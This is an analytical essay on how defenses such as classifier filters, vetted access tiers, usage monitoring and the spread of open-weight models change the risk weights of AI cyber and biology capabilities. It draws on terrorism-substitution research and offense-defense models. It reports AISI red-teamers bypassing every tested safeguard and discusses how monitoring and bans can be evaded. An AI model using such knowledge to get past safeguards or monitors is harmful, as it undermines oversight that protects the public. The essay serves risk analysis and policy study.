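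The technology site VKTR reports that the filter acts in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure does not measure how often the filter is right. If a million sessions included 100 malicious ones and the filter acted in 5% of them, at least 49,900 of its 50,000 interventions would hit harmless users. Anthropic concedes that the filter may catch harmless requests, according to *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access*. Developers have a commercial reason to loosen a filter that annoys customers, so its failure rate can change even if the model does not.

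### How well filters hold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by having experts pose as attackers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The answers they then got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

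Getting past safeguards now takes more effort, at least for the best-defended systems. AISI timed how long an expert took to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

A risk model needs the probability that an attacker gets help, which can't be read directly from the hours needed to bypass a filter. Suppose all would-be attackers had the expert's skill, and nine in ten would persist for 10 minutes but only one in ten for seven hours. Raising the time needed from 10 minutes to seven hours would then cut the chance of getting help from 90% to 10%. The same improvement might change very little against a state's hackers, who can spend weeks on the problem. A stronger filter therefore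 shifts weight toward pathways that persistent and skilled attackers use.

Progress has also been uneven. AISI found that the same model could be much harder to misuse for biology than for other purposes, and that some recent models failed against simple, widely known attacks. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded, so more capable models were not reliably better protected. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defenses. A filter that works well for biology but badly for hacking shifts risk weight to hacking skills, much as patching one route shifted it to phishing.

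### Access by tier

Anthropic's publicly available models block most cybersecurity work, because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals who pass the company's vetting. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malware. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems. Specialized Access, for a small number of verified organizations, has the fewest safeguards.

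The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a 50-task benchmark.

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | At most 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards at all | 0 | 34 |

On a weighted scale, the same model would score 0, at most 0.08, or 0.68 on these tasks, depending on who was using it. The figures come from Anthropic's own evaluation. For unvetted users, every block came on the first prompt, so the test shows how the filter treats a plain request but not how long it would hold against an expert who keeps trying, which is what AISI measured.

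According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), vetted users accept closer monitoring in exchange for lighter filters. Anthropic is relying more on knowing who users are and monitoring what they do, and less on blocking requests.

### Who could use a Mythos-class model in 2026

The tiers followed a quick series of changes. In April 2026, only the organizations in Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos Preview. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that this was why it had not released one to the public. It promised a general release once it had developed much stronger safeguards.

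That release came 18 days later, on June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. According to VKTR, they are the same underlying model with different access controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* adds that organizations already using Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5 the same day. Notices on the launch page show that Anthropic suspended access to both models and later restored it.

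In those 18 days, Anthropic may have finished safeguards it had been building for months. Fortune reports that the company tested the classifiers extensively before launch. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements how much the safeguards improved and how much risk the company decided to accept.

A risk model from April that assumed only about 50 trusted organizations could get Mythos-class hacking help would have been out of date in nine weeks. By June anyone could use the AI model, and an attacker's chance of getting dangerous help from it depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

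### What a filter does to a weight

In the two-route example, attackers break into a company's network through software flaws or by phishing. Suppose attackers find a usable exploit in 5% of attempts without AI and in 40% with unrestricted help from a strong model. Phishing produces five successful attacks a year with or without AI, and the company has not yet sped up its patching. If attackers get the model's help with probability a, their average success rate at finding exploits is 0.05 + 0.35a.

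| Situation | Chance of getting help | Successful attacks a year | Weight of exploit-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter never fails | 0% | 6.3 | 0.10 |
| The filter fails in 10% of attempts | 10% | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| A second company offers an equal model, and its filter fails half the time | 55% | 11.1 | 0.27 |
| Anyone can download an equal model | 100% | 15 | 0.33 |

The first company's filter works equally well in the last three rows, but attackers can get the capability elsewhere. The weight in the last row equals the undefended weight.

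Vetted tiers matter less in this example if the vetting works. If 2% of attempts came through a vetted account with no filter, and the filter for everyone else failed 10% of the time, the chance of getting help would rise from 10% to 11.8% and the weight from 0.15 to 0.16. If poor vetting let 30% of attempts through such accounts, the weight would be 0.24.

A filter applies to one service, but people use the same capability weights to score many AI systems, so a weight that assumes one company's filter will understate the danger of an unfiltered model with the same ability. When comparing systems, it makes more sense to count a developer's filter in that system's own test result, as in the table of tiers, and to base the weight on what attackers can get from all sources together. Testers still need the unfiltered result, because a safeguard that works today is a poor reason to stop testing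 the model's underlying ability.

### How open-weight models end a filter's effect

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained files, so anyone can download and run it. (These "weights" are the numbers inside the model, not capability weights.) AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes a model permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the classifiers or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards that come with the files.

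Some of these safeguards are weak to begin with. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, allow it to help develop exploits. CAISI also found that they block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models it used for comparison.

A filter on a closed model therefore limits misuse only until roughly the day an open-weight model with the same ability appears. Estimating that date requires knowing how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI measured the lag on hacking tasks in July 2026, and Lee and Barry (2026) did so in October for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest cyber result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December. For general ability, Raschka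 (2026) compared release dates on a common index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | An index of cyber ability |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | Three new simulated networks |
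| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | General ability |

The figure of about five months is the time from the launch of Mythos 5 on June 9 to the Chinese company Moonshot AI's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's files on November 4. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It concludes that the shorter gap of July 2026 has broadly held since.

The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks whose questions are private but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, so public benchmarks may understate how far behind open-weight models are. Raschka's 64 days had grown to 93 by December 3 because no better open-weight model had come out, but the release-day figure sets a filter's end date. Raschka also notes that developers may reach a score privately before releasing anything, which gives them and their partners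 a longer head start. Glasswing's partners, for example, had a Mythos-class model almost seven months before Kimi's files appeared.

Developers of open-weight models have tried to delay the end date. In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Lee and Barry ranked it as the top open-weight model on cyber, so the restriction seems to have lasted about two months. Moonshot instead reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before publishing it, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. This may partly explain why the model is further behind on hacking than in general. It still matched the best closed model of June on AISI's networks.

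The cost of running open-weight models does little to prolong a filter's usefulness. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, although DeepSeek did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, so a filter on a closed service can no longer keep that skill from attackers.

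The filter still matters for tasks that only closed models can do. As open and closed models improve, that set shifts toward harder tasks. For now, hacking tasks that Kimi can do should receive nearly their undefended weights, and the filters on closed services should lower the weights of only harder tasks.

### The adaptation buffer

If filters can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, their value depends on what people do with the delay. Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that limiting who has an ability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The policy researcher Helen Toner developed the point in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

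Toner argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so the number of people who could build or run a model capable of it keeps growing. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. A permanent ban would become both more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls were costly but somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

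Toner would use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, put new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, expand DNA screening and stockpile protective equipment. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of an ability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

The main objection is that the buffer may be too short. Toner accepts that several threats could arrive at once, that some defenses could be very hard to build, and that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a discovery would end the buffer without any new release. Papadatos of SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, which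 is faster than a hospital can.

The patching figures support this objection. If companies patched half of their remaining vulnerable machines every three months, they would have patched 68% in the five months between Mythos 5 and Kimi's files, but only 39% in 64 days. Companies also can't start patching until a patch exists, and most of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source reports still had no known patch in November. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

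Others object that restricting strong models leaves many defenders without them. The AI platform Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but Papadatos calls this claim overstated. Vetted tiers partly answer the objection by giving some defenders access before attackers get it, but a small hospital is unlikely to have a security team that could apply.

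During the buffer period, the undefended weight serves as a forecast of the weight after the filter's effect ends. In the example above, exploit-finding has a weight of 0.15 while the filter works and 0.33 once anyone can download an equal model. But suppose the company uses the buffer period to speed up its patching, as in the original two-route example. When the filter's effect ends, attackers succeed seven times a year instead of 15, and the weight is 0.14, about where it was before. An analyst who saw only the steady weight could easily miss that faster patching had replaced the filter.

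### Monitoring as a deterrent

Usage review usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it is more effective against people who need help repeatedly. Suppose review has an independent 20% chance of catching each malicious session, and a ban ends the attempt. An attack that needs two sessions would finish unnoticed 64% of the time, and one that needs 20 sessions would do so 1.2% of the time. Monitoring therefore shifts risk weight toward abilities that help an attacker in a single exchange. The size of this shift also depends on account checks, because a ban does little to stop someone who can return under another name.

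Monitoring also needs records. Anthropic keeps traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days and says it will use the data only for safety purposes, according to *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access*. If investigators trace an attack to the service two months later, the ordinary records may have been deleted.

Some people will not try to misuse a monitored AI service because they expect the developer to notice. Nobody can count these people directly, and some of them will use an unmonitored service instead. A modeler who credits monitoring with a large drop in attempts should explain what those attackers did instead.

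### What threat reports can and cannot measure

Developers also publish reports on the misuse they detect. Unlike benchmarks, these reports show which steps real attackers want help with. For example, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators used Claude to break complex attacks into parts and automate 80–90% of the work. This is evidence for giving weight to the ability to carry out many steps in sequence, which a test of short, separate tasks would miss.

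But a developer can report only misuse that happened on its own service and that it noticed. For each kind of help:

reported cases = real cases × share on the reporting service × share noticed there

Two invented rows show what this does to the proportions.

| Kind of help | Real cases | On the service | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing phishing emails | 600 | 50% | 5% | 15 |
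| Developing exploits | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20 |

Exploit development makes up 25% of the real cases and 57% of the reported ones. A request for an exploit looks more suspicious than a request for a polite email about an invoice, which looks like ordinary office work. Weights taken from threat reports will therefore be too high for suspicious-looking requests and too low for ordinary-looking ones.

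A second bias works in the opposite direction and can make reports from closed services understate the skills that their filters block best. The better a filter blocks some kind of help, the more reason attackers have to get that help from an open-weight model, whose developer can't see how it is used. In the example, if only 2% of exploit developers still used the service, it would report two of their cases, and exploit development would fall to 12% of the total. This bias has probably grown since November, when a model comparable to Mythos 5 on hacking became free to download.

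Evidence from victims can fill some of the gap. In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. If those agents ran on the attackers' own machines, no developer would have had a record of the attack.

Comparing the two kinds of evidence would also give an estimate of how much misuse nobody reports. Suppose a developer lists 40 AI-assisted attacks, investigators working for victims list 50, and 10 attacks are on both lists. The investigators found a quarter of the developer's cases, so if they also found a quarter of all cases, the true total is about 200. The estimate would be too low if the developer had told the investigators about some of the attacks, because the lists would then overlap more than by chance.

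Lists of attacks reported by victims would also help to explain a decline in a developer's reported cases. Monitoring might have deterred attackers, or they might have moved to a model that nobody monitors. The developer's figures would fall in both cases, but the number of AI-assisted attacks on victims would fall only if attackers had been deterred.

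## How attackers respond and where the offense-defense balance goes

Substitution is when an attacker switches to another pathway because the first has become harder, such as by leaving a monitored AI service for an unmonitored one. The classic evidence on substitution comes from terrorism, where governments introduced certain defenses on known dates and researchers had counts of several kinds of attack from before and after.

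### What metal detectors did to terrorism

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that the number of hijackings worldwide per quarter had averaged more than 16, and that it immediately fell by almost 11 and stayed down.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988 of transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country. Sandler gives their estimates:

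| Kind of attack | Change per quarter |
|---|---|
| Hijackings | 14 fewer |
| Hostage-taking that did not involve planes | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

These three changes add up to about five more attacks a quarter, but they are not the whole effect, because threats also fell.

An older method, intervention analysis, studies one kind of attack at a time. It adds a variable to a statistical model that equals 0 before a policy and 1 afterward, and the variable's coefficient is the estimated effect. Enders and Sandler combined this with vector autoregression, which predicts the count of each kind of attack from recent counts of every kind. If only the previous quarter matters, such a model has the form:

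yₜ = c + Ayₜ₋₁ + bDₜ + eₜ

In this equation, y is the list of counts, c is a list of constants, D is the 0-or-1 variable, b is the policy's immediate effect on each kind of attack, and e is random noise. The matrix A describes how last quarter's counts affect this quarter's. Because of this carryover, the policy's long-run effect is (I − A)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. With only one kind of attack, if half of any change carries over to the next quarter, an immediate drop of 5 grows into a lasting drop of 10. With several kinds, the model can also capture a rise in kidnappings that follows a fall in hijackings.

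Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, explain why terrorists would switch to other kinds of attack when a defense makes one kind harder. A group divides its limited resources so that the last dollar spent on each kind brings the same expected gain. The defense lowers the gain from that kind, so the group moves resources to the others. A policy that shrinks the group's total resources should reduce every kind of attack.

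Attackers may also switch to more harmful attacks. After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, according to Sandler. But assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected buildings increased, whereas the earlier attacks had usually injured nobody.

The fall in hijackings is well supported. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) used a different statistical method and found that new attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. How far attackers switched to other kinds of attack is less certain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarizes a meta-analysis of five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell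 by about six per unit of time and other attacks rose by 6.8, but the combined change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they do not independently confirm one another.

Some of the rise in other attacks may also have been unrelated to metal detectors. In the US State Department counts that Sandler reprints, transnational attacks averaged 290 a year from 1968 to 1972 and 501 a year from 1973 to 1988. A variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 1973 can pick up any lasting change that began around then. The recent counts in the model absorb some of this growth, but perhaps not all. But growth in terrorism cannot explain why hijackings fell.

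### The two-route example after attackers react

In the two-route example, where attackers use software flaws or phishing, faster patching cut the expected number of successful attacks from 15 to 7 a year. The calculation assumed that attackers kept making 100 attempts a year by each route.

They have a reason not to. Before the patch, an attempt succeeded with probability 0.1 by exploit and 0.05 by phishing. After it, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, so phishing has become the better route. Suppose 60 of the 100 exploit attempts switch to phishing, while the rest come from attackers who are skilled only at exploits. The expected numbers of successes are then:

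exploit route: 40 × 0.02 = 0.8

phishing route: 160 × 0.05 = 8

| Situation | Total successes | Weight of exploit-finding | Weight of network movement | Weight of phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 15 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| After it, nobody switches | 7 | 0.143 | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| After it, 60 attempts switch | 8.8 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| After it, all 100 switch | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

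A model that omits the 60 switched attempts understates the remaining harm by a fifth and the rise in phishing's weight by a third (0.19 instead of 0.29).

The patch is still worth having, since it prevents 6.2 successful attacks a year even after attackers switch to phishing. But this assumes that every successful attack does the same damage. If a successful phishing attack did more than about three times the damage of a successful exploit, the patch would increase total harm once attackers switched, as the embassy walls may have done.

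An elasticity also depends on whether it counts attackers who switch methods. With attempts held fixed, a 1% improvement in phishing raises total successes by 0.9%. If the improvement also leads one more attacker to switch from exploits to phishing, total successes rise by about 1.3%. A capability that draws attackers from other routes should therefore get more weight than the usual fixed-attempts calculation gives it.

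### The dispute over fixed probabilities

Risk analysts have argued for years about whether a model may treat attackers' choices as fixed. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. It had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes and unnecessary complexity, and questioned how the assessment modeled terrorists' behavior.

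The assessment used an event tree, a branching diagram of the ways an attack could unfold. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the review, the tree had 17 stages. At 12 of them, the attackers made a choice, such as which type of target to attack, and experts assigned a probability to each option.

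Five members of the review committee summarized the objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Experts had estimated the probability of a terrorist's decision the way they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure, but terrorists look for weak points and choose the attack that best serves their goals. According to a draft that DHS quotes, the committee thought the probability of such a choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

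Parnell and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that multiplying many small probabilities makes a serious threat look negligible, and that the method would have dismissed the risk of the September 11 attacks. If a terrorist group will certainly attack one of 1,000 equally attractive targets, each target has a 0.1% probability of being attacked, but the probabilities still add up to 100%, so the threat looks negligible only to someone who considers a single scenario. The more serious problem is that protecting one target raises the probabilities for the other 999, and fixed inputs don't reflect that change.

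The committee also criticized DHS for dividing every agent's risk by an undisclosed total so that the average risks added up to 1. According to the review, this step "damages the results irreparably" for decisions about managing risk, because nobody could recover the actual expected deaths. Capability weights also add up to 1, so they lose the same information unless someone publishes the original total with them.

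The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a related argument in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), which criticized a formula behind several methods of setting priorities for protecting US infrastructure. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage. One weakness is that these factors can be correlated, because attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed.

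In the two-route example, multiplying the averages underestimates the number of successful exploits. Attackers made 100 exploit attempts in the year before the patch, with a success rate of 10%, and 40 in the year after, with a success rate of 2%. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 70, by the average success rate, 6%, gives 4.2 successes a year. The true average is 5.4, because attackers made most of their attempts when they were more likely to succeed.

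Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and uses those predictions to choose one, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. Parnell and colleagues proposed three alternatives, one of which adds a third level. In that model, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks a target, and the defender responds with what it has bought.

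### What defenders of fixed probabilities replied

In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said the experts had considered terrorists' goals and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. At a meeting in 2007, committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed that an intelligence analyst could combine all of this into one number. DHS also objected that the committee's preferred models assumed terrorists know which attack would do the most damage, which even the US government's models cannot always predict. A realistic model would need data on how much damage terrorists expect, and DHS said those data do not exist.

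DHS had also commissioned a technical note from the risk researchers Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, who polled other specialists. DHS concluded from the note that using expert probabilities was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate. A second, simpler DHS analysis had confirmed 75–80% of the department's priorities. That agreement supports the ranking under the defenses of 2006, but it does not test whether the ranking would hold if the defenses changed.

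Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns terrorists or machines. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on what they know. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a success with either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

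A defender using a fixed analysis would expect attack B and defend only against B. That is the right choice if the attacker can learn nothing more. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000. The best defense therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, even when the defender's initial estimates are accurate.

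Brown and Cox also show that publishing a risk estimate can make it false. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the top-ranked attacks never happen. Attackers who are unsure what works may instead copy the defender's ranking, in which case the top-ranked attack happens because of its rank. Published capability weights could influence attackers in the same two ways, though nobody appears to have measured this.

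Pollock's point holds for a given set of defenses. An expert can account for attackers' reasoning in a single probability, but has to re-estimate it for every new defense. A capability weight based on fixed probabilities can therefore describe present danger well but be a poor guide to the effect of a patch that companies have not yet installed.

The two approaches can also be used together. In the two-route example, a model with fixed attempts predicts seven successes after the patch and a phishing weight of 0.36. A model in which every attacker picks the best route predicts 10 successes and a weight of 0.5. The assumed true values, 8.8 and 0.455, lie between these because only some attackers switch. A modeler who cannot predict how many will switch could publish both ends of the range. Brown and Cox similarly recommend using a set of possible probabilities and choosing the defense with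 the smallest worst-case expected loss.

### What the offense-defense balance is

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. One way to measure it is by how much attackers must spend, for each dollar defenders spend, to have a given chance of success. If $1 of attack offsets $10 of defense, the balance favors offense.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that attackers often have the advantage because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They add that AI can favor offense in one field and defense in another. Sandler gives an extreme example of a cheap attack, the 1993 World Trade Center bomb, which cost $400 and did $550 million in damage. But this is one successful attack, and the balance also depends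 on failed attempts and on what defenders spend.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, in ground invasions and in cyberattacks that use software flaws. In both models, growing investment favors offense at first and defense once investment is high enough. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and suggest it may apply to AI that scales up things people can already do.

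A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 10 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each unit of searching finds 10% of the flaws that the searching side has not yet found. Defenders close every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have not.

| Units of searching by each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
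|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 7 | 52% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.15 |

When attackers and defenders both search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use most of what they find. As both search more, their findings overlap more, until defenders have already closed nearly everything that attackers discover. AI that let both sides search seven times as much would help attackers if each side started at one unit of search, but hurt them if each started at seven.

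The turn toward defense has conditions. The defenders' investment has to grow along with the attackers'. The supply of flaws has to be limited, so new code, or a new model that finds flaws earlier ones missed, can restart the process. Defenders also have to close what they find. If they close only a fraction f of the flaws they find, and each side finds a share q, the number of flaws attackers can use is:

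10q(1 − fq)

The number of usable flaws peaks at q = 1/(2f). Since q cannot exceed 1, it never passes the peak if f is one half or less, and more searching by both sides never reduces the number of usable flaws. With f at 0.12, that number would rise toward 8.8 of the 10 as both sides search more.

Of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects, 12% are known to have been fixed, whereas Mozilla fixed the flaws it found in Firefox 150 with an Anthropic model. The same increase in searching for flaws could therefore help the defenders of a well-staffed browser but the attackers of a volunteer project, so flaw-finding would need a different risk weight for each.

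### What AI has done to the balance so far

The cyber evidence from 2025 and 2026 looks more like the early part of this pattern, when offense has the advantage. The number of disclosed flaws roughly doubled, but attackers also exploited more flaws each month, by Google's count. These counts cannot show how much of the increase AI caused, but AI has made it much cheaper for attackers to turn a published fix into an exploit.

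*Always Account for Adaptation*, an essay on how society responds to new threats, is more optimistic about cybersecurity. It argues that most people have poor security but rarely suffer serious harm, because skilled attackers are few and their time is expensive. AI may change that, but people with poor security can improve it a lot at low cost, and AI will help defenders too. This is a good reason to doubt predictions that assume defenses stay the same, but it is weaker evidence about organizations such as hospitals, where improvements can be expensive and disruptive.

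In biology, DNA screening comes closest to the search model. Patches closed most of the gap that AI-redesigned proteins had opened, though only at companies that screen their orders. Other parts of biology do not fit the model, because finding a weakness in the human body does not let anyone remove it the way a programmer can fix a flaw in software. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test, make and deliver it. Attackers also face slow physical work, and the language models of mid-2025 did not clearly help novices with it. The balance in biology therefore depends on how quickly each side can do physical work, and AI has so far changed that work less than it has changed searching through code.

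### Whether defenders rebalance until weights settle

Some people expect the weights to settle without anyone re-estimating them. When attacks on one route become more dangerous, defenders spend more on that route, until further spending would cost more than the harm it prevents. A forecast that extends attackers' progress but leaves out this response will overestimate the risk.

Suppose each extra $1 million a year that a company spends on defending a route halves the expected harm there. The company keeps increasing its spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of harm, which happens when the remaining harm is $1 million divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about $1.44 million a year. If AI then doubles the harm attackers can do on that route, the company spends another $1 million a year and the remaining harm returns to $1.44 million. In this model, the attackers' progress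 ends up raising the company's security spending instead of the harm, and *Always Account for Adaptation* predicts the same for much of AI's impact.

If the company defends the exploit route at this cost but has to spend $2 million to halve the harm from phishing, harm from phishing settles at $2.89 million, twice the harm from the exploit route. The weights for the same three capabilities are then 0.167 for exploit-finding, 0.5 for network movement and 0.333 for phishing. As long as the company keeps responding, these weights stay the same however good attackers become at either route.

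In this case, which is the best one for fixed weights, rebalancing can protect the weights from progress in attack. But they still depend on what defense costs, and AI changes that too. If AI-written patches halved the cost of defending the exploit route, harm on that route would settle at $0.72 million and phishing's weight would rise to 0.4.

### Speed, resources and the ability to see an attack

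The model also assumes that defenders respond immediately. If the harm attackers can do doubles every T months and defenders respond L months late, the remaining harm is 2^(L/T) times its settled level. Suppose the harm attackers can do doubles every six months on two routes that would otherwise cause equal harm, and defenders respond after three months on the first and 12 months on the second. The remaining harm is then 1.4 times its settled level on the first route and four times on the second, so the second accounts for 74% of the total. These shares stay constant as long as the doubling time and the delays do. If the doubling time falls to three months on both routes, the second route's share rises to 89%.

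In cybersecurity, browsers can update themselves overnight, while many companies take months to install a patch. In biology, the DNA screening patch took ten months and the new US screening policy took 18 months. The weights of abilities that exploit slow defenses will therefore be above their settled levels, and will move whenever AI progress speeds up or slows down.

Defenders also need enough money and a reason to spend it. A company that suffers only half the harm from a breach, because its customers suffer the rest, will stop spending when the total harm is twice the level in the model. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may not be able to afford even that much. The mismatch is larger in biology, where a DNA synthesis company pays for screening but a pandemic would harm the whole world.

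Defenders may also push attacks onto one another. Sandler describes a "deterrence race", in which each country spends too much on protecting itself because part of the benefit comes from sending terrorists elsewhere. But countries spend too little on weakening terrorist groups, because everyone would share the benefit. Companies can also push ransomware attacks onto others. If a bank strengthens its defenses, its own losses may stabilize while the attackers move to clinics, so weights based on the bank's records would not reflect the attacks on clinics.

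Finally, defenders have to notice that an attack has become easier. *Always Account for Adaptation* concedes that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in a few hands and very sudden. Only selected organizations could use Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had announced it, so other defenders at least had warning. Ordinary cybercrime also gives defenders frequent feedback, since a ransomware victim learns of the attack from the ransom demand. Espionage gives much less, because a successful spy may stay hidden for years. So the risk weights of abilities used in ransomware are more likely to settle than those of abilities used in espionage.

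Defenders in biology get almost no feedback of this kind, because hardly anyone attempts an attack. The essay's main precedent is COVID-19, where most societies responded strongly but late. When a pathogen spreads from person to person, many people can die before a late response works. Defenders can find weaknesses earlier by testing, which is how Microsoft's researchers found the gap in DNA screening. Rebalancing in biology therefore depends on people continuing to look for weaknesses without attacks to prompt them.

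## The argument that weights must be re-estimated continually

If defenders' responses don't hold the weights steady, people who publish weighted scores have to update the weights or accept that they will go out of date. The argument for updating them continually has five premises:

1. Weights derived from harm pathways depend on defenses.
2. Defenses change materially while people are using a score.
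3. They change by different amounts on different pathways.
4. Analysts can estimate the change with an error smaller than the change itself.
5. Out-of-date weights cost more than re-estimation does.

The premise that the weights depend on defenses follows from how analysts calculate the weights, except for weights taken from a model's structure alone. The other four premises depend on evidence.

### Whether defenses change enough to matter

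A change in the weights is material if it would alter a conclusion that people draw from the score. In the patching example, one AI system was good at exploits and the other was equally good at phishing, so they score the same when exploits and phishing cause equal harm. Before the patch, exploits caused twice as much harm as phishing, so the ranking would reverse if that ratio fell by more than half, and the patch cut it by a factor of five. If one system did better on every task, no change in the weights could reverse the ranking.

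Large changes happened within 2026. In April, only selected organizations could use a Mythos-class model, and by November anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. The changes were also uneven, because well-staffed projects such as Firefox fixed far more of the AI-discovered flaws than volunteer projects did.

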